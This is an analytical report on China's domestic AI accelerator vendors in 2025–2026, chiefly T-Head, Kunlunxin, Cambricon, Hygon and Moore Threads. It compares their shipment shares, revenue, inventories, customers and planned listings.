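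Cost was one of Baidu's early reasons for making its own chips. Its founder, Robin Li, said that buying a chip cost $10,000 while Baidu could make one for 20,000 yuan (about $3,000), according to 伯虎财经, a column on the Chinese technology site DoNews. If the 20,000 yuan leaves out design costs, the saving depends on how many chips Baidu makes, because it has to spread those costs over all of them. Alibaba's *Fiscal Year 2026 Annual Report* (2026) also describes plans to design T-Head's chips together with the group's cloud infrastructure and AI models, partly to make inference cheaper.

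Baidu has published an example of how a parent company tunes software for its own chip. Engineers used an automated research system to speed up Baidu's Ernie 5.5 Flash model on Kunlunxin's P800, and specified which code it could change. The system proposed changes, tested them and recorded the failures. In low-latency tests, the best version generated text about 6.2 times as fast as the original. One failed attempt replaced a specialized method of passing data between chips with a general one and made the model 14% slower. These are company claims from a sponsored article on Caixin's website. If the results are typical, much of a chip's speed comes from software written for one model, and a new outside customer would have to repeat that work.

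### What counts as a shipment within one group?

When Cambricon sells a card to an unrelated company, an invoice and a delivery mark the shipment. A chip that T-Head supplies to Alibaba Cloud could be counted as shipped when T-Head receives it from the foundry, when a server builder installs it, or when the server arrives at an Alibaba data center. IDC has not published which point it uses, and the choice could move chips from one half-year to the next. If 20,000 chips left T-Head in June and reached a data center in July, they would add a percentage point to T-Head's first-half share only if IDC counted them before they arrived.

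A single large project can shift a small vendor's market share. Baidu has switched on a cluster of 30,000 P800s, according to 虎嗅网. That equals more than a quarter of Kunlunxin's shipments in 2025, or 1.5% of the Chinese market in the first half of 2026. One project of that size could account for all or nearly all of Kunlunxin's rise from 2.9% to 4%.

Published accounts don't help with the timing. Alibaba's group revenue excludes chips that T-Head sells to Alibaba Cloud, because sales within a group cancel out. Alibaba (2026) also combined T-Head and the cloud business into one segment, AI Cloud and Compute Services, in its June-quarter results. The segment's revenue rose 45% to 48.4 billion yuan, but Alibaba gave no separate figure for chips.

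For the same reason, banks disagree about how to value T-Head. JPMorgan valued it at $25 billion to $62 billion, or about 18 to 44 times annual revenue, according to *估值相差370亿美元，平头哥上市，市场到底在争论什么？* (2026), from the Chinese financial outlet 和讯. Nomura considered T-Head too opaque to value separately, so it applied a multiple of about 8.5 to Alibaba's whole cloud business. 和讯 objected to treating T-Head like Cambricon or Hygon, whose revenue comes mainly from outside customers that buy chips, cards or servers directly.

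In-house shipments are also weaker evidence that a chip is competitive, because Alibaba may choose T-Head's chips to save money or secure its supply even when a rival's are better. Cloud customers who rent the chips choose them independently, but during a shortage the alternative may be a long wait.

### T-Head's Zhenwu chips

Alibaba formed T-Head in 2018 by combining C-Sky Microsystems, a chip designer it had bought, with the chip team of its research institute, Damo Academy. T-Head's AI accelerators are called Zhenwu. It also designs ordinary processors and chips for storage and networking.

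T-Head launched the Zhenwu 810E in January 2026. According to Yicai Global's *Alibaba’s T-Head Launches AI Chip With Triple the Computing Performance*, the chip has 96 GB of memory, exchanges data with neighboring chips at 700 GB per second, and is for both training and inference. Caixin Global (2026) called it a processor for language-model inference and compared it with the A800 and H20, which Nvidia made for China under American export limits. Caixin Global also put shipments in the hundreds of thousands, so T-Head had been delivering Zhenwu chips in volume well before the public launch.

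The Zhenwu M890 followed on 20 May. According to TMTPost's *Alibaba's T-Head Unveils Zhenwu M890 AI Chip for Agentic Workloads* (2026), it has three times the performance of the 810E, 144 GB of HBM and links of 800 GB per second. Memory capacity grew by half and link speed by only 14%. Inference often depends on how quickly a chip can fetch data as well as how quickly it can calculate, so customers may see less than a threefold gain. The M890 also supports FP4, a format that stores each number in four bits. Part of the claimed improvement could come from this format, which makes calculations faster but less precise.

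Alibaba offers the M890 in the Panjiu AL128, a supernode with 128 accelerators. Chief executive Eddie Wu told analysts in November that Alibaba had been renting out these supernodes through its cloud since August, 凤凰网 reported. The M890 contributed little to the 133,000 units that IDC counted for the first half, unless T-Head delivered many of them before the launch, as it did with the 810E.

Alibaba says the next chip, the Zhenwu V900, should triple performance again. In May, T-Head planned to release it in the third quarter of 2027. *连续13个季度三位数增长，阿里AI商业化进入收获期* (程, 2026) reported that Alibaba now expects volume production in the first quarter of 2027 and large-scale commercial use of V900 clusters in the second. On the August earnings call, Alibaba's managers said that the next chip would gradually reach tape-out, when a designer sends the finished design to the foundry, during the second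 half of 2026, according to 虎嗅网. The new schedule is tight, with at most nine months between tape-out and volume production.

Alibaba wants the V900 for training as well as inference. Chinese developers have usually trained their models on foreign chips and run them on domestic ones. Wu said in November that Alibaba was already training its next Qwen language model on T-Head's chips, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power* (2026). He expected the chips to fully support training at the largest scale by the first quarter of 2027.

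### Who uses T-Head's chips?

In March 2026 Alibaba announced that T-Head had delivered 470,000 AI chips by February and had annualized revenue of more than 10 billion yuan (about $1.5 billion), according to the Taiwanese research firm TrendForce (2026). Annualized revenue is projected from a shorter period, so T-Head may never have earned that much in an actual year.

T-Head shipped accelerators at a rate of about 266,000 a year in the first half of 2026. Dividing 10 billion yuan in revenue by that number gives roughly 38,000 yuan ($5,500) per accelerator. This isn't a market price, because the revenue may include T-Head's other chips and Alibaba can influence what its own cloud business pays.

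Alibaba also stated that more than 60% of T-Head's accelerators serve outside customers. The National CIO Review's *Alibaba Details AI Push Alongside Stronger Cloud Growth* adds that they do so through Alibaba Cloud. The 60% therefore measures who uses the chips, and Alibaba could have bought every one. If the same proportion applied to the first half of 2026, outside customers used about 80,000 of the accelerators shipped and Alibaba's own services used about 53,000.

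Alibaba counted more than 650 outside customers in August, up from more than 400 in March. The August figure covers the whole Zhenwu family, according to Alibaba's results, although 虎嗅网 attributed it to the M890 alone. CnTechPost's *Alibaba releases new AI chip, stepping up hardware race* (2026) named China Telecom, the carmaker FAW and Shanghai Pudong Development Bank among the main clients.

Customer numbers don't measure volume, because a company that rents eight chips counts as much as one that rents 8,000. Alibaba has said more specifically that in May it had more than 100,000 Zhenwu cards on its public cloud, where over 30 carmakers and self-driving companies used them, according to SMM's *T-Head's Self-Developed AI Chips Gain Traction in Auto Industry* (2026). That is only about a third of the outside use that Alibaba claims, since 60% of all deliveries by then would have been around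 300,000 chips. Some customers may use the rest on private systems that Alibaba Cloud manages, or the 100,000 may be an old minimum.

Direct sales are harder to trace. Telecompaper's *Alibaba revenue jumps 10% in September quarter on AI cloud growth* reported that Alibaba's results separate recurring cloud revenue from "compute equipment solutions", which may include servers with Zhenwu chips. Revenue from outside customers grew 64% including equipment and 67% excluding it, so equipment sales grew more slowly than cloud services.

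Alibaba's plans could reduce the share of T-Head's chips that goes to outside customers. Wu said that T-Head would probably supply the vast majority of Alibaba's new AI chips after 2027, and that its best chips would go first to the group's own models and close partners. But T-Head needs outside buyers for investors to value it as an independent chipmaker. It applied for a Hong Kong listing on 11 September, and Alibaba announced the plan on 10 November, according to 东方财富网's *从“内部车间”到独立IPO* (2026). T-Head would remain a subsidiary, but 和讯 expects a separate listing to make it easier for other cloud companies to buy its chips.

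### Why did T-Head's share stay at 6.6%?

Weak demand is the least likely explanation. Alibaba's capital spending rose 75% in the June quarter to 67.7 billion yuan, although the company attributed part of the increase to ordinary processors and more expensive components. 虎嗅网 also reported that Alibaba and Tencent together had reserved more than 450,000 of Huawei's 950PR chips. Alibaba would have had less reason to reserve Huawei's chips if T-Head could have supplied all the accelerators it needed.

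Limited manufacturing capacity is a better-supported explanation. In March Wu expected T-Head's supply of high-quality chips to expand through 2026 and 2027, and in November Alibaba was still increasing production. 虎嗅网 cited an estimate that Huawei has 43% of the capacity of an advanced SMIC production process and Cambricon has 9% to 11%, with no figure for T-Head. This evidence is consistent with a shortage, but it doesn't show which foundry makes T-Head's chips or explain T-Head's shipments in the first half.

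The change from the 810E to the M890 may also have slowed deliveries. Customers could have postponed orders once they expected a much faster chip, or T-Head could have cut production of the older one early. The M890 appeared about six weeks before the end of the half-year, so the timing fits, but there is no direct evidence that either happened.

It is also possible that T-Head's share did rise. Alibaba's cumulative total went from 470,000 chips in February to 560,000 by 20 May, so T-Head delivered about 90,000 in 81 to 108 days, depending on the date of the February figure. At that pace it would have delivered 150,000 to 200,000 over the half-year, or 7.5% to almost 10% of the market. Allowing for rounding in both totals widens the range to 134,000 to 223,000, and IDC's figure of 133,000 is still just below it.

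Both counts can be correct if deliveries were uneven. T-Head would then have delivered about 43,000 chips in the rest of the half-year, at roughly half the daily pace. A slow start to the year or a dip around the M890's launch would produce this pattern. Alternatively, IDC may count chips later than Alibaba does, for example when they arrive in finished servers.

Alibaba's cumulative total as of February is also high compared with IDC's figure for 2025. Subtracting the 265,000 units that IDC counted that year leaves 205,000 for the years before 2025 and the first weeks of 2026. If IDC's first-half figure is right, T-Head shipped at most about 43,000 of these in 2026. So either T-Head shipped at least about 160,000 before 2025, or Alibaba's total includes chips that IDC doesn't count.

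Limited supply is the best-supported reason for slow growth, and the product change may have contributed. T-Head's shipments may still have grown from a year earlier.

### Kunlunxin's P800 and its successors

Kunlunxin began as a team that Baidu set up in 2011 to speed up AI calculations. Baidu presented its first chip in 2018, started using it on a large scale in 2020 and made the unit a separate company in 2021. Kunlunxin has since brought three generations of chips to market.

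Kunlunxin's main accelerator is the P800. Shen Dou, who runs Baidu's cloud business, said the P800 handled the great majority of Baidu's inference before the company offered it to other industries. In August, Baidu said Kunlunxin had delivered several P800 clusters on the scale of 10,000 cards since 2025, TMTPost reported. Kunlunxin's customers include internet, finance, energy and manufacturing companies, and their installations range from a few dozen cards to tens of thousands.

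Kunlunxin's best-documented success outside Baidu is a tender for inference equipment by China Mobile, the state-owned telecom operator. Kunlunxin won 70% of two lots and all of a third, and 和讯 put the orders at more than 1 billion yuan. This is better evidence of competitiveness than Baidu's own use because China Mobile could have bought from someone else. But the tender was for inference, so it doesn't show how well the P800 trains large models.

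Kunlunxin has relied on the P800 for longer than T-Head has relied on its competing chip. Baidu announced two successors, the M100 and M300, in November 2025 as part of a roadmap to 2030, according to DoNews. A year later, 东方财富网's *百度第三季度GPU云收入增长191%，昆仑芯M100预计年底前具备量产条件* (2026) reported that Baidu expected the M100 to be ready for mass production by the end of 2026. The M100 therefore did not contribute to Kunlunxin's growth in the first half.

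Baidu also sells whole systems under the name Tianchi. In November 2026 it presented a Tianchi supernode with 1,024 accelerators, eight times as many as Alibaba's AL128, and planned to put it into commercial use in 2027. A larger supernode can spread a model over more chips without sending data through a slower outside network, but chip count alone doesn't determine which system is faster. A unit count includes every accelerator inside a system, so the system's size doesn't affect it.

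### How much does Kunlunxin depend on Baidu?

Baidu's results do not list Kunlunxin's revenue separately. The nearest figures are for AI cloud infrastructure, whose revenue rose 94% year on year to 8.2 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026, according to 凤凰网科技's *百度第三季度营收308.1亿元 核心AI新业务收入132亿元* (2026). Revenue from GPU cloud, Baidu's rental of accelerators, rose 191%.

That growth doesn't reliably indicate Kunlunxin's shipments. Baidu's cloud may also rent out chips from other makers, and revenue can rise when customers use existing chips more fully. The investment bank Goldman Sachs directly linked the cloud business's improvement to higher use of its existing computing capacity, according to the sponsored article on Caixin's website.

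Banks estimate Kunlunxin's revenue at about 2 billion yuan in 2024, 3.5 billion in 2025 and 6.6 billion in 2026, according to 降噪NoNoise's *昆仑芯为何需要一场「带货式」IPO？* (2026). The 2025 estimate may not be independent, because KrASIA's *Baidu's Kunlunxin plans Hong Kong IPO* (2025) reported that the company itself had projected 3.5 billion yuan for that year.

If that projection was right, Kunlunxin's 2025 revenue was about 30,000 yuan ($4,400) for each of the 116,000 accelerators it shipped. At the same rate, it would have to ship about 219,000 accelerators in 2026 to reach the forecast revenue of 6.6 billion yuan. It shipped 70,000 to 90,000 in the first half, which leaves 129,000 to 149,000 for the second. Unless it raises prices or sells more complete systems, its shipments would have to grow much faster than IDC has recorded so far.

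Reports differ on how much of Kunlunxin's revenue comes from Baidu. 和讯 reported that Baidu accounted for 61.5% in 2025 and outside customers for 38.5%. 降噪NoNoise and Pandaily's *Baidu Plans Spin-Off of Kunlunxin Chip Unit for Independent Hong Kong Listing* put the outside share at around 40%, but TrendForce and The Next Web (2026) put it at more than 50%.

The difference may come from chips that Baidu buys and then rents to others, which can count as either sales to Baidu or outside business. Kunlunxin also had a reason to emphasize its independence before a listing. The lower estimate seems safer because three accounts roughly agree on it and one gives an exact percentage.

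Even Kunlunxin's outside sales, about 40% of its revenue, may depend heavily on one buyer. With total revenue of 3.5 billion yuan, those sales would have been about 1.35 billion to 1.4 billion yuan in 2025. China Mobile's orders were worth more than 1 billion yuan, so they would have made up most of that if Kunlunxin delivered them within the year. Baidu has named other customers, including China Merchants Bank, China Southern Power Grid, the carmaker Geely and the phone maker vivo, but has not disclosed the size of their orders.

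### The Kunlunxin listing

Kunlunxin filed for a Hong Kong listing on 1 January 2026, and Baidu announced the filing the next day, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Chip Unit Kunlunxin Files for Hong Kong IPO* (2026). In May, Kunlunxin began formal preparations for a second listing on Shanghai's STAR Market, a board for technology companies. Baidu owned 57.67% of Kunlunxin at that point and plans to keep it as a subsidiary. In August, Baidu's managers said only that the listing process was continuing.

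Baidu said in a regulatory filing that greater financial transparency was one reason for the listing, according to Marketing-Interactive. A prospectus would normally separate sales to Baidu from other sales, which would settle much of the dispute over Kunlunxin's customers.

The listing could also affect future shipments. In June the news site The Information reported that Kunlunxin wanted a valuation of $50 billion and had asked investors to buy chips worth three to seven times their planned share purchase. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to The Straits Times' *Baidu’s AI chip unit Kunlunxin targets $64.6 billion Hong Kong IPO* (2026). An investor told 降噪NoNoise that the arrangement was a statement of intent, with no binding amount or deadline.

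The reported terms would be hard to enforce quickly. At the lowest multiple, investors who bought about $325 million of shares would have to order chips worth Kunlunxin's entire expected revenue for 2026. If they did, later shipment figures would partly reflect demand for Kunlunxin's shares. The first-half count probably includes few of these chips, since the report appeared two days before the period ended.

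### Outside sales and growth compared

T-Head is larger by every available measure, but Kunlunxin has grown faster since 2025. Their outside business is hard to compare because Alibaba's percentage is about who uses its chips, while the estimates for Kunlunxin are about where its revenue comes from.

| | T-Head | Kunlunxin |
|---|---|---|
| Units, Jan–June 2026 | 133,000 | 70,000–90,000 |
| Change from half of 2025 | about 0 | +21% to +55% |
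| Annual revenue | above 10 billion yuan (run rate, company claim) | about 3.5 billion yuan (2025, estimate) |
| Outside business | more than 60% of chips, by user (company claim) | about 40% of revenue, by buyer (estimate) |
| Main route to outsiders | rental through Alibaba Cloud | direct sales and rental through Baidu's cloud |

If Kunlunxin's unit sales were split between Baidu and outside buyers in the same proportion as its revenue, outside buyers bought 27,000 to 36,000 of its accelerators in the first half of 2026. Other customers used its chips through Baidu's cloud, but no figure is public. Outside users probably made more use of T-Head's chips, equivalent to about 80,000 units based on Alibaba's percentage for outside use. To match Kunlunxin in direct sales, however, T-Head would have had to sell at least a fifth of its first-half output to outside buyers, and Alibaba has published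 no figure for such sales.

Kunlunxin has also narrowed the gap in total shipments. T-Head shipped 2.3 times as many accelerators as Kunlunxin in 2025, but 1.5 to 1.9 times as many in the first half of 2026. That change is less certain than it looks, because one large Baidu cluster could explain much of Kunlunxin's growth, and Alibaba's delivery figures suggest that IDC may have undercounted T-Head's shipments.

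## How did Cambricon reach 5%?

Cambricon raised its share by selling far more data-center chips in a market that barely grew. Its revenue more than doubled to 5.996 billion yuan (about $890 million) in the first half of 2026, which the company attributed mainly to financial and internet customers. Much of its money is now tied up in materials and unfinished chips. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is reportedly a major customer, but Cambricon has not confirmed this in the results it published in 2026.

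### The Siyuan chips

The brothers Chen Yunji and Chen Tianshi founded Cambricon in 2016 (Zheng, 2026, *Chinese AI Chip Giant Cambricon Posts First Annual Profit*). Chen Tianshi, a former researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, runs the company and owns 28% of it. It listed in Shanghai in 2020 and made its first annual profit in 2025.

Cambricon (寒武纪) sells its data-center accelerators under the name Siyuan. It designs them for training and inference in many kinds of AI work, including language, images and speech. In its annual report, *2025年年度报告* (2026), the company argues that such chips suit the main operations of AI better than GPUs do, and so have an advantage in speed and power use. It sells the accelerators as chips, cards and complete servers, and also builds clusters with partners' equipment.

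The company also makes chips for devices outside data centers. One of these, the Siyuan 220, has sold more than a million units since its launch, but IDC's count excludes such chips.

Siyuan chips have their own programming language and their own instruction set (the basic commands a processor can carry out), so code written directly for Nvidia's chips needs rewriting. Most developers use higher-level tools such as PyTorch, and Cambricon's software translates their models into commands for its chips. The company still has to adapt and tune that software for new models. By mid-2026 its inference software supported the GLM, DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax model families, according to 每经网's *寒武纪交出半年报* (2026). Cambricon was still adapting its training software to DeepSeek, Qwen and Tencent's Hunyuan.

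Cambricon discloses little about its current hardware. The product history in its annual report ends with the Siyuan 370 and gives no speeds or memory sizes. Analysts have credited much of the company's recent growth to a newer chip, the Siyuan 590, but it has no official specifications, so it can't be reliably compared on paper with Nvidia's H200 or Huawei's 950PR. According to 华尔街见闻's *寒武纪上半年营收、净利双双翻倍* (2026), Cambricon's products still trail the leading foreign makers' in versatility and software. The company is developing a new chip architecture but has given no release date.

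Sales are indirect evidence of quality. Internet companies test an accelerator for two years or more before buying it in bulk, according to Huatai Securities research cited in *国产GPU的“信创替补”时代结束了* (智械岛, 2026). Cambricon's chips have probably passed such tests, though a buyer may accept a weaker chip when better ones are hard to get.

### When did sales jump?

The table combines figures from the annual report, press accounts of the half-year report and 寒武纪's *2026年第三季度报告* (2026). The figure for the first quarter of 2026 is the half-year total minus the second-quarter figure.

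| Quarter | Revenue (billion yuan) | Change on previous quarter | Net profit (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan–Mar 2025 | 1.11 | – | 0.36 |
| Apr–June 2025 | 1.77 | +59% | 0.68 |
| July–Sept 2025 | 1.73 | −2% | 0.57 |
| Oct–Dec 2025 | 1.89 | +9% | 0.45 |
| Jan–Mar 2026 | 2.89 | +53% | 1.01 |
| Apr–June 2026 | 3.11 | +8% | 1.30 |
| July–Sept 2026 | 3.53 | +13% | 1.40 |

Cambricon's revenue was nearly flat from the spring of 2025 to the end of the year, then rose by half in one quarter. If shipments followed the same pattern, the company had about 3% of the market in the second half of 2025 and made most of its gain in early 2026, later than the smaller vendors did as a group.

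Cambricon's net profit rose 123% from a year earlier to 2.311 billion yuan in the first half of 2026. It grew faster than revenue partly because research spending rose only 30%, to 702 million yuan.

Cambricon kept growing after the first half of 2026. Its revenue grew faster in the third quarter than in the second, and its revenue for the first nine months was 47% higher than for all of 2025. 中国证券报's *国产AI芯片龙头，业绩同比增长147%，存货超百亿元* (2026) described quarterly growth as slowing in the third quarter, which is true of profit but not of revenue.

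### What do the inventories show?

Cambricon relies on outside manufacturers, so it has to commit money long before a customer pays for a finished card. The amounts below are in billions of yuan.

| | End of 2025 | End of June 2026 | End of Sept 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | 4.94 | 8.25 | 11.66 |
| Prepayments to suppliers | 0.74 | 2.91 | 3.04 |
| Advance payments from customers | 0.001 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
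| Total liabilities | 1.59 | about 4.6 | 7.24 |
| Cash | 1.32 | about 1.2 | 0.56 |

Cambricon's inventory grew in the first half, mainly in raw materials and goods out for processing, according to a broker's note summarized in 中财网's *寒武纪半年报净利暴增122% AI算力弹性加速释放* (2026). The broker called this strategic stockpiling ahead of higher demand, so most of the increase was probably not unsold finished cards.

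Some of the inventory may instead be processors waiting for memory. In August the investment bank Morgan Stanley lowered its target price for Cambricon's shares because its supply-chain research found deliveries below expectations. The bank named slow growth in production capacity and the supply of memory as possible causes, as 财新网's *寒武纪上半年净利润同比翻倍 营收增速逐季放缓* (2026) reported. Both explanations for the inventory can be true, and in either case the inventory does not show how many accelerators Cambricon could deliver at short notice.

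Cambricon's inventory is large even for a company growing this fast. Its gross margin was about 56%, so the goods it sold in the third quarter cost it about 1.5 billion yuan. The inventory at the end of September would last nearly two years at that pace, compared with about a year and a half at the end of 2025. Cambricon is evidently preparing for much higher sales.

Suppliers financed much of the latest increase in inventory. From June to September, inventory rose by 3.4 billion yuan and total liabilities by 2.6 billion. At the end of September, Cambricon owed 6.8 billion yuan in bills and notes, mostly to suppliers, and had 4.4 billion in cash and short-term investments. It had no bank loans, but it needs to keep selling its inventory or raise new money to pay what it owes.

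Customers had paid only 141 million yuan in advance, about 1% of the inventory's value. They may have placed firm orders without paying a deposit, but Cambricon carries most of the financial risk if they cancel or delay. It could probably resell memory chips, but a half-finished processor of its own design has no other buyer and loses value once a better chip comes out. Writing off a tenth of the September inventory would cost about 1.2 billion yuan, more than 80% of the third quarter's net profit.

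李 (2026), in *AI芯片需求持续释放，寒武纪Q3营收同比增长104.47%，净利润增147.74%*, also wrote that the inventory secures later deliveries but ties up cash until customers pay. Operating cash flow for the first nine months was only 228 million yuan, compared with a net profit of 3.7 billion.

Cambricon has a stronger reason than most companies to stockpile. The company and some of its subsidiaries are on the US Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology to them. Changing suppliers would be costly and could delay deliveries. A smaller stock would reduce the risk of write-downs but leave the company more exposed to supply interruptions.

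### Who buys the chips?

Cambricon's annual report lists its main users in 2025 by industry: telecom operators, banks and other financial companies, and internet companies. The company credited its growth in the first half of 2026 to work with leading financial and internet companies.

Outside analysts also emphasize internet companies. 华泰证券's *Inventory Levels on the Rise, Focus on New Product Iterations* (2026) attributed the growth in late 2025 to steady shipments to internet clients. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, reported from a TrendForce conference that in June 2026 China's largest internet companies were rapidly deploying more chips from Huawei, Cambricon and other domestic suppliers.

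The evidence about ByteDance is weaker. 智械岛 called Cambricon a core supplier to ByteDance for both inference and training, but gave no source. It also cited a Reuters report that ByteDance was discussing an order for at least 50,000 chips from Iluvatar CoreX, which would become ByteDance's third supplier of such chips after Huawei and Cambricon. A September article on 虎嗅网 treated ByteDance's connection with Cambricon only as frequent market talk.

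ByteDance is therefore probably a customer, but none of these accounts gives ByteDance's share of Cambricon's revenue. That share could easily be large, because ByteDance has set aside about 85 billion yuan for AI chips in 2026, according to 智械岛. That is more than six times Cambricon's revenue target for the year.

According to a broker's note that 中财网 summarized in October, Cambricon's customers were concentrated, but the company had a clear view of future orders. Having a few large buyers can make sales easier to plan, but it leaves Cambricon exposed if one of them changes supplier. ByteDance could switch, since it is designing its own chips and may add Iluvatar CoreX as a supplier. Cambricon would then have to find other buyers for the chips it is preparing.

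### Do revenue and units tell the same story?

Cambricon's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 85% higher than half of its 2025 total. Its shipments, as counted by IDC, were 55% to 72% higher on the same basis. If all of Cambricon's revenue came from the accelerators IDC counted, revenue per accelerator rose by 7% to 19%.

Higher prices alone do not explain the difference. If Cambricon had charged 7% to 19% more for accelerators that cost the same to make, its gross margin would have risen from 55% in 2025 to between 58% and 62%. It was still 55% in the first half of 2026, so the cost of each accelerator must have risen about as fast as the revenue from it.

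A shift to newer chips that cost more to make would produce this pattern, as would higher memory prices that Cambricon passed on to customers. Selling complete servers and clusters could also raise revenue without adding accelerators. But the processors, storage and switches that a chipmaker buys for a cluster tend to lower its gross margin, as 智械岛 explained, so a large shift to clusters is less likely.

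Timing could matter too, if IDC and Cambricon record some chips in different half-years. Cambricon's revenue also includes licensing and chips for devices outside data centers, which may have grown at a different rate.

The gap may also come from the unit figures. If the Southern Metropolis Daily's upper limit of 100,000 accelerators was only approximate, Cambricon could have shipped about 107,000, which would match the growth in revenue exactly and still round to 5% of the market. The accounts therefore support IDC's finding of rapid growth, but they can't confirm the exact number of units.

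### Revenue targets to 2028

In July 2026, when its shares traded at 1,128 yuan, Cambricon published a plan to reward employees with the right to buy shares at 750 yuan each. 寒武纪's *2026年限制性股票激励计划（草案）摘要公告* (2026) ties the reward to cumulative revenue. Employees can receive their full allocation if the company reaches the target, 80% if it reaches only the minimum, and nothing if it falls short of that.

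| Period | Target | Minimum | Final year's revenue if each target is just met |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 13.5 | 10.8 | 13.5 |
| 2026–2027 | 40.5 | 32.4 | 27.0 |
| 2026–2028 | 100 | 80 | 59.5 |

Meeting all three targets exactly would mean doubling revenue in 2027 and more than doubling it again in 2028, to about nine times the 2025 level. The plan states that its targets are neither forecasts nor commitments to investors. Cambricon still repeated them when it discussed its outlook in *关于公司近期生产经营情况的公告* (寒武纪, 2026), a statement released with its third-quarter results. Its share price had by then fallen 37% from its June peak, according to *寒武纪前三季度营收净利润双双翻倍，营收95亿元、存货116亿元* (郑, 2026).

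Six senior executives and two other employees also have profit targets. They receive their full allocation only if profit before the cost of share awards reaches about 9.2 billion yuan in 2027 and 13.8 billion in 2028. At the revenue targets, those profits would be 34% of revenue in 2027 and 23% in 2028, compared with 41% in the first nine months of 2026. The plan therefore allows for much lower profit margins as sales grow.

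The 2026 target is achievable. Cambricon needs about 4 billion yuan of revenue in the fourth quarter, 13% more than in the third, and has nearly reached the minimum already. The later targets depend on making far more chips and on customers being willing to buy them. The September inventory is consistent with those targets, because goods that cost 11.7 billion yuan would sell for about 27 billion at the current margin, as much as the plan implies for all of 2027.

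Cambricon might meet its 2026 target and still fall below 5% of the market. If shipments rise in line with revenue, it would deliver about 113,000 to 125,000 accelerators in the second half. IDC's forecast implies a market of about 2.75 million units in those six months, so Cambricon's share would fall to 4.1% to 4.6%.

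## Who are Hygon, Moore Threads and the smaller vendors?

Hygon and Moore Threads are the smallest of the five named vendors in the 38%. Each probably shipped 50,000 to 70,000 accelerators in the first half of 2026. Hygon is a profitable maker of server processors that also sells accelerators, while Moore Threads is a GPU company that has nearly stopped losing money. MetaX, Iluvatar CoreX, Enflame and Biren probably shipped part of the unnamed remainder of 295,000 to 365,000 units. Together with AMD, they could account for the remainder's GPUs, but not most of its non-GPU accelerators.

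### Hygon's two kinds of chips

Hygon (海光信息) sells CPUs and accelerators for servers. Its CPUs run operating systems, databases and business software. They use x86, the instruction set of Intel's and AMD's processors, and Hygon began designing them in 2016 under a license from AMD. Hygon calls its accelerators DCUs. An AI server needs both kinds of chips because the CPU manages the work that the accelerators do in parallel.

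海光信息's *2025年年度报告* (2026) describes the DCU as a type of general-purpose GPU, which supports the assumption that IDC puts it in the GPU class. The chip has built-in HBM and suits training and inference. It also handles the high-precision numbers that scientific simulations need, so some of the units IDC counts may do little AI work.

Hygon's main selling point is software. Many AI programs rely on CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its GPUs. Hygon offers what it calls a "CUDA-like" environment, meant to let customers move existing programs to its chips with few changes. By mid-2026 Hygon had adapted its software to more than 400 AI models, according to 每经网's *海光信息的高增长有多少“含金量”* (2026), up from 365 at the end of 2025. It is hard to judge the chips' speed from this count, and the examples in Hygon's annual report include ChatGPT, whose main models OpenAI does not release for others to run.

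### Who buys from Hygon?

Hygon sells its chips mainly to server makers, which build them into machines for end users. According to its annual report, users of the DCU include China's tax and customs administrations, local governments, state-owned banks, the three big telecom operators and internet companies.

One customer bought 8.15 billion yuan of Hygon's products in 2025, or 57% of its sales. The five largest customers bought 90%. The filing does not name the largest customer, which is a related party that increased its purchases for a "special project". Sugon, a server maker, is the obvious candidate because it owns 28% of Hygon. The two companies planned to merge until Hygon's board dropped the idea in December 2025.

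Given this concentration, a single project could account for much of the increase in Hygon's share from 2.1% in 2025 to 3%, though the filing doesn't specify whether the special project used accelerators, CPUs or both. If IDC counts accelerators by tracking finished servers, chips in a server maker's warehouse would also appear in its data later than in Hygon's revenue.

### What do Hygon's accounts reveal about accelerators?

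Hygon's revenue rose 67% to 9.10 billion yuan ($1.35 billion) in the first half of 2026, and its net profit rose 50% to 1.80 billion yuan, according to 海光信息's *2026年半年度报告摘要* (2026). The company reports CPUs and accelerators as a single product line, "high-end processors", so its sales tables don't show how much revenue came from accelerators.

The unit figures only slightly narrow the estimate of how much of Hygon's revenue came from accelerators. Cambricon earned 60,000 to 67,000 yuan of revenue per accelerator in the same period. If Hygon earned as much on each one, accelerators brought in a third to half of its revenue. Moore Threads earned at most 25,000 to 35,000 yuan per accelerator, and at that rate accelerators would account for 14% to 27% of Hygon's revenue.

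Hygon's falling gross margin suggests that accelerators are becoming more important to it. The margin was 55.6% in the first quarter, down 5.6 percentage points from a year earlier. A broker's note, *业绩符合此前预告，CPU+DCU 双芯战略驱动高增* (2026), attributed the fall to a larger proportion of accelerators in Hygon's product mix, which have lower margins than CPUs. 中财网's *海光信息全栈AI算力爆发 DCU适配头部大模型* (2026) summarized broker research that gave the same explanation in September.

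Hygon itself blamed higher prices for raw materials and memory-related parts. Both explanations may be right, since memory prices especially affect the cost of accelerators with HBM. The margin is therefore weak evidence that accelerator sales grew faster than CPU sales, and it doesn't show how many accelerators Hygon sold.

Quarterly revenue shows more clearly when the growth happened. Hygon's revenue was 5.46 billion yuan in the first half of 2025 and 8.91 billion in the second, then rose only 2% in the first half of 2026. If its accelerator shipments followed the same pattern, Hygon shipped about 31,000 in the first half of 2025, 51,000 in the second and 52,000 in the first half of 2026. The last number is near the bottom of the range that fits its 3% share. Like the smaller vendors as a group, Hygon probably made most of its gain during 2025.

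Some of Hygon's revenue in early 2026 also came from older orders. At the end of 2025, the company held 2.02 billion yuan that customers had paid for goods it had yet to deliver. By the end of June, deliveries had reduced that to 19 million yuan, 每经网 reported. Those deliveries could account for more than a fifth of first-half revenue, and new advance payments had not replaced the old ones.

Hygon is nevertheless preparing for more sales. At the end of June it had 7.52 billion yuan of inventory and had paid suppliers 4.77 billion in advance, 65% more than six months earlier. Because of this stockpiling, its operations used 428 million yuan of cash in the first half of 2026, after generating 2.18 billion in the same period of 2025.

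### Moore Threads

Moore Threads makes GPUs that can render graphics as well as run AI models. It sells graphics cards for personal computers and accelerators for data centers, but IDC counts only the accelerators. The company also builds whole clusters, using CPUs, storage and network switches bought from other companies.

Moore Threads' revenue rose 147% to 1.736 billion yuan in the first half of 2026. Its gross profit rose 104% to 989 million yuan and its net loss shrank by 96% to about 11.6 million yuan, Global Times reported.

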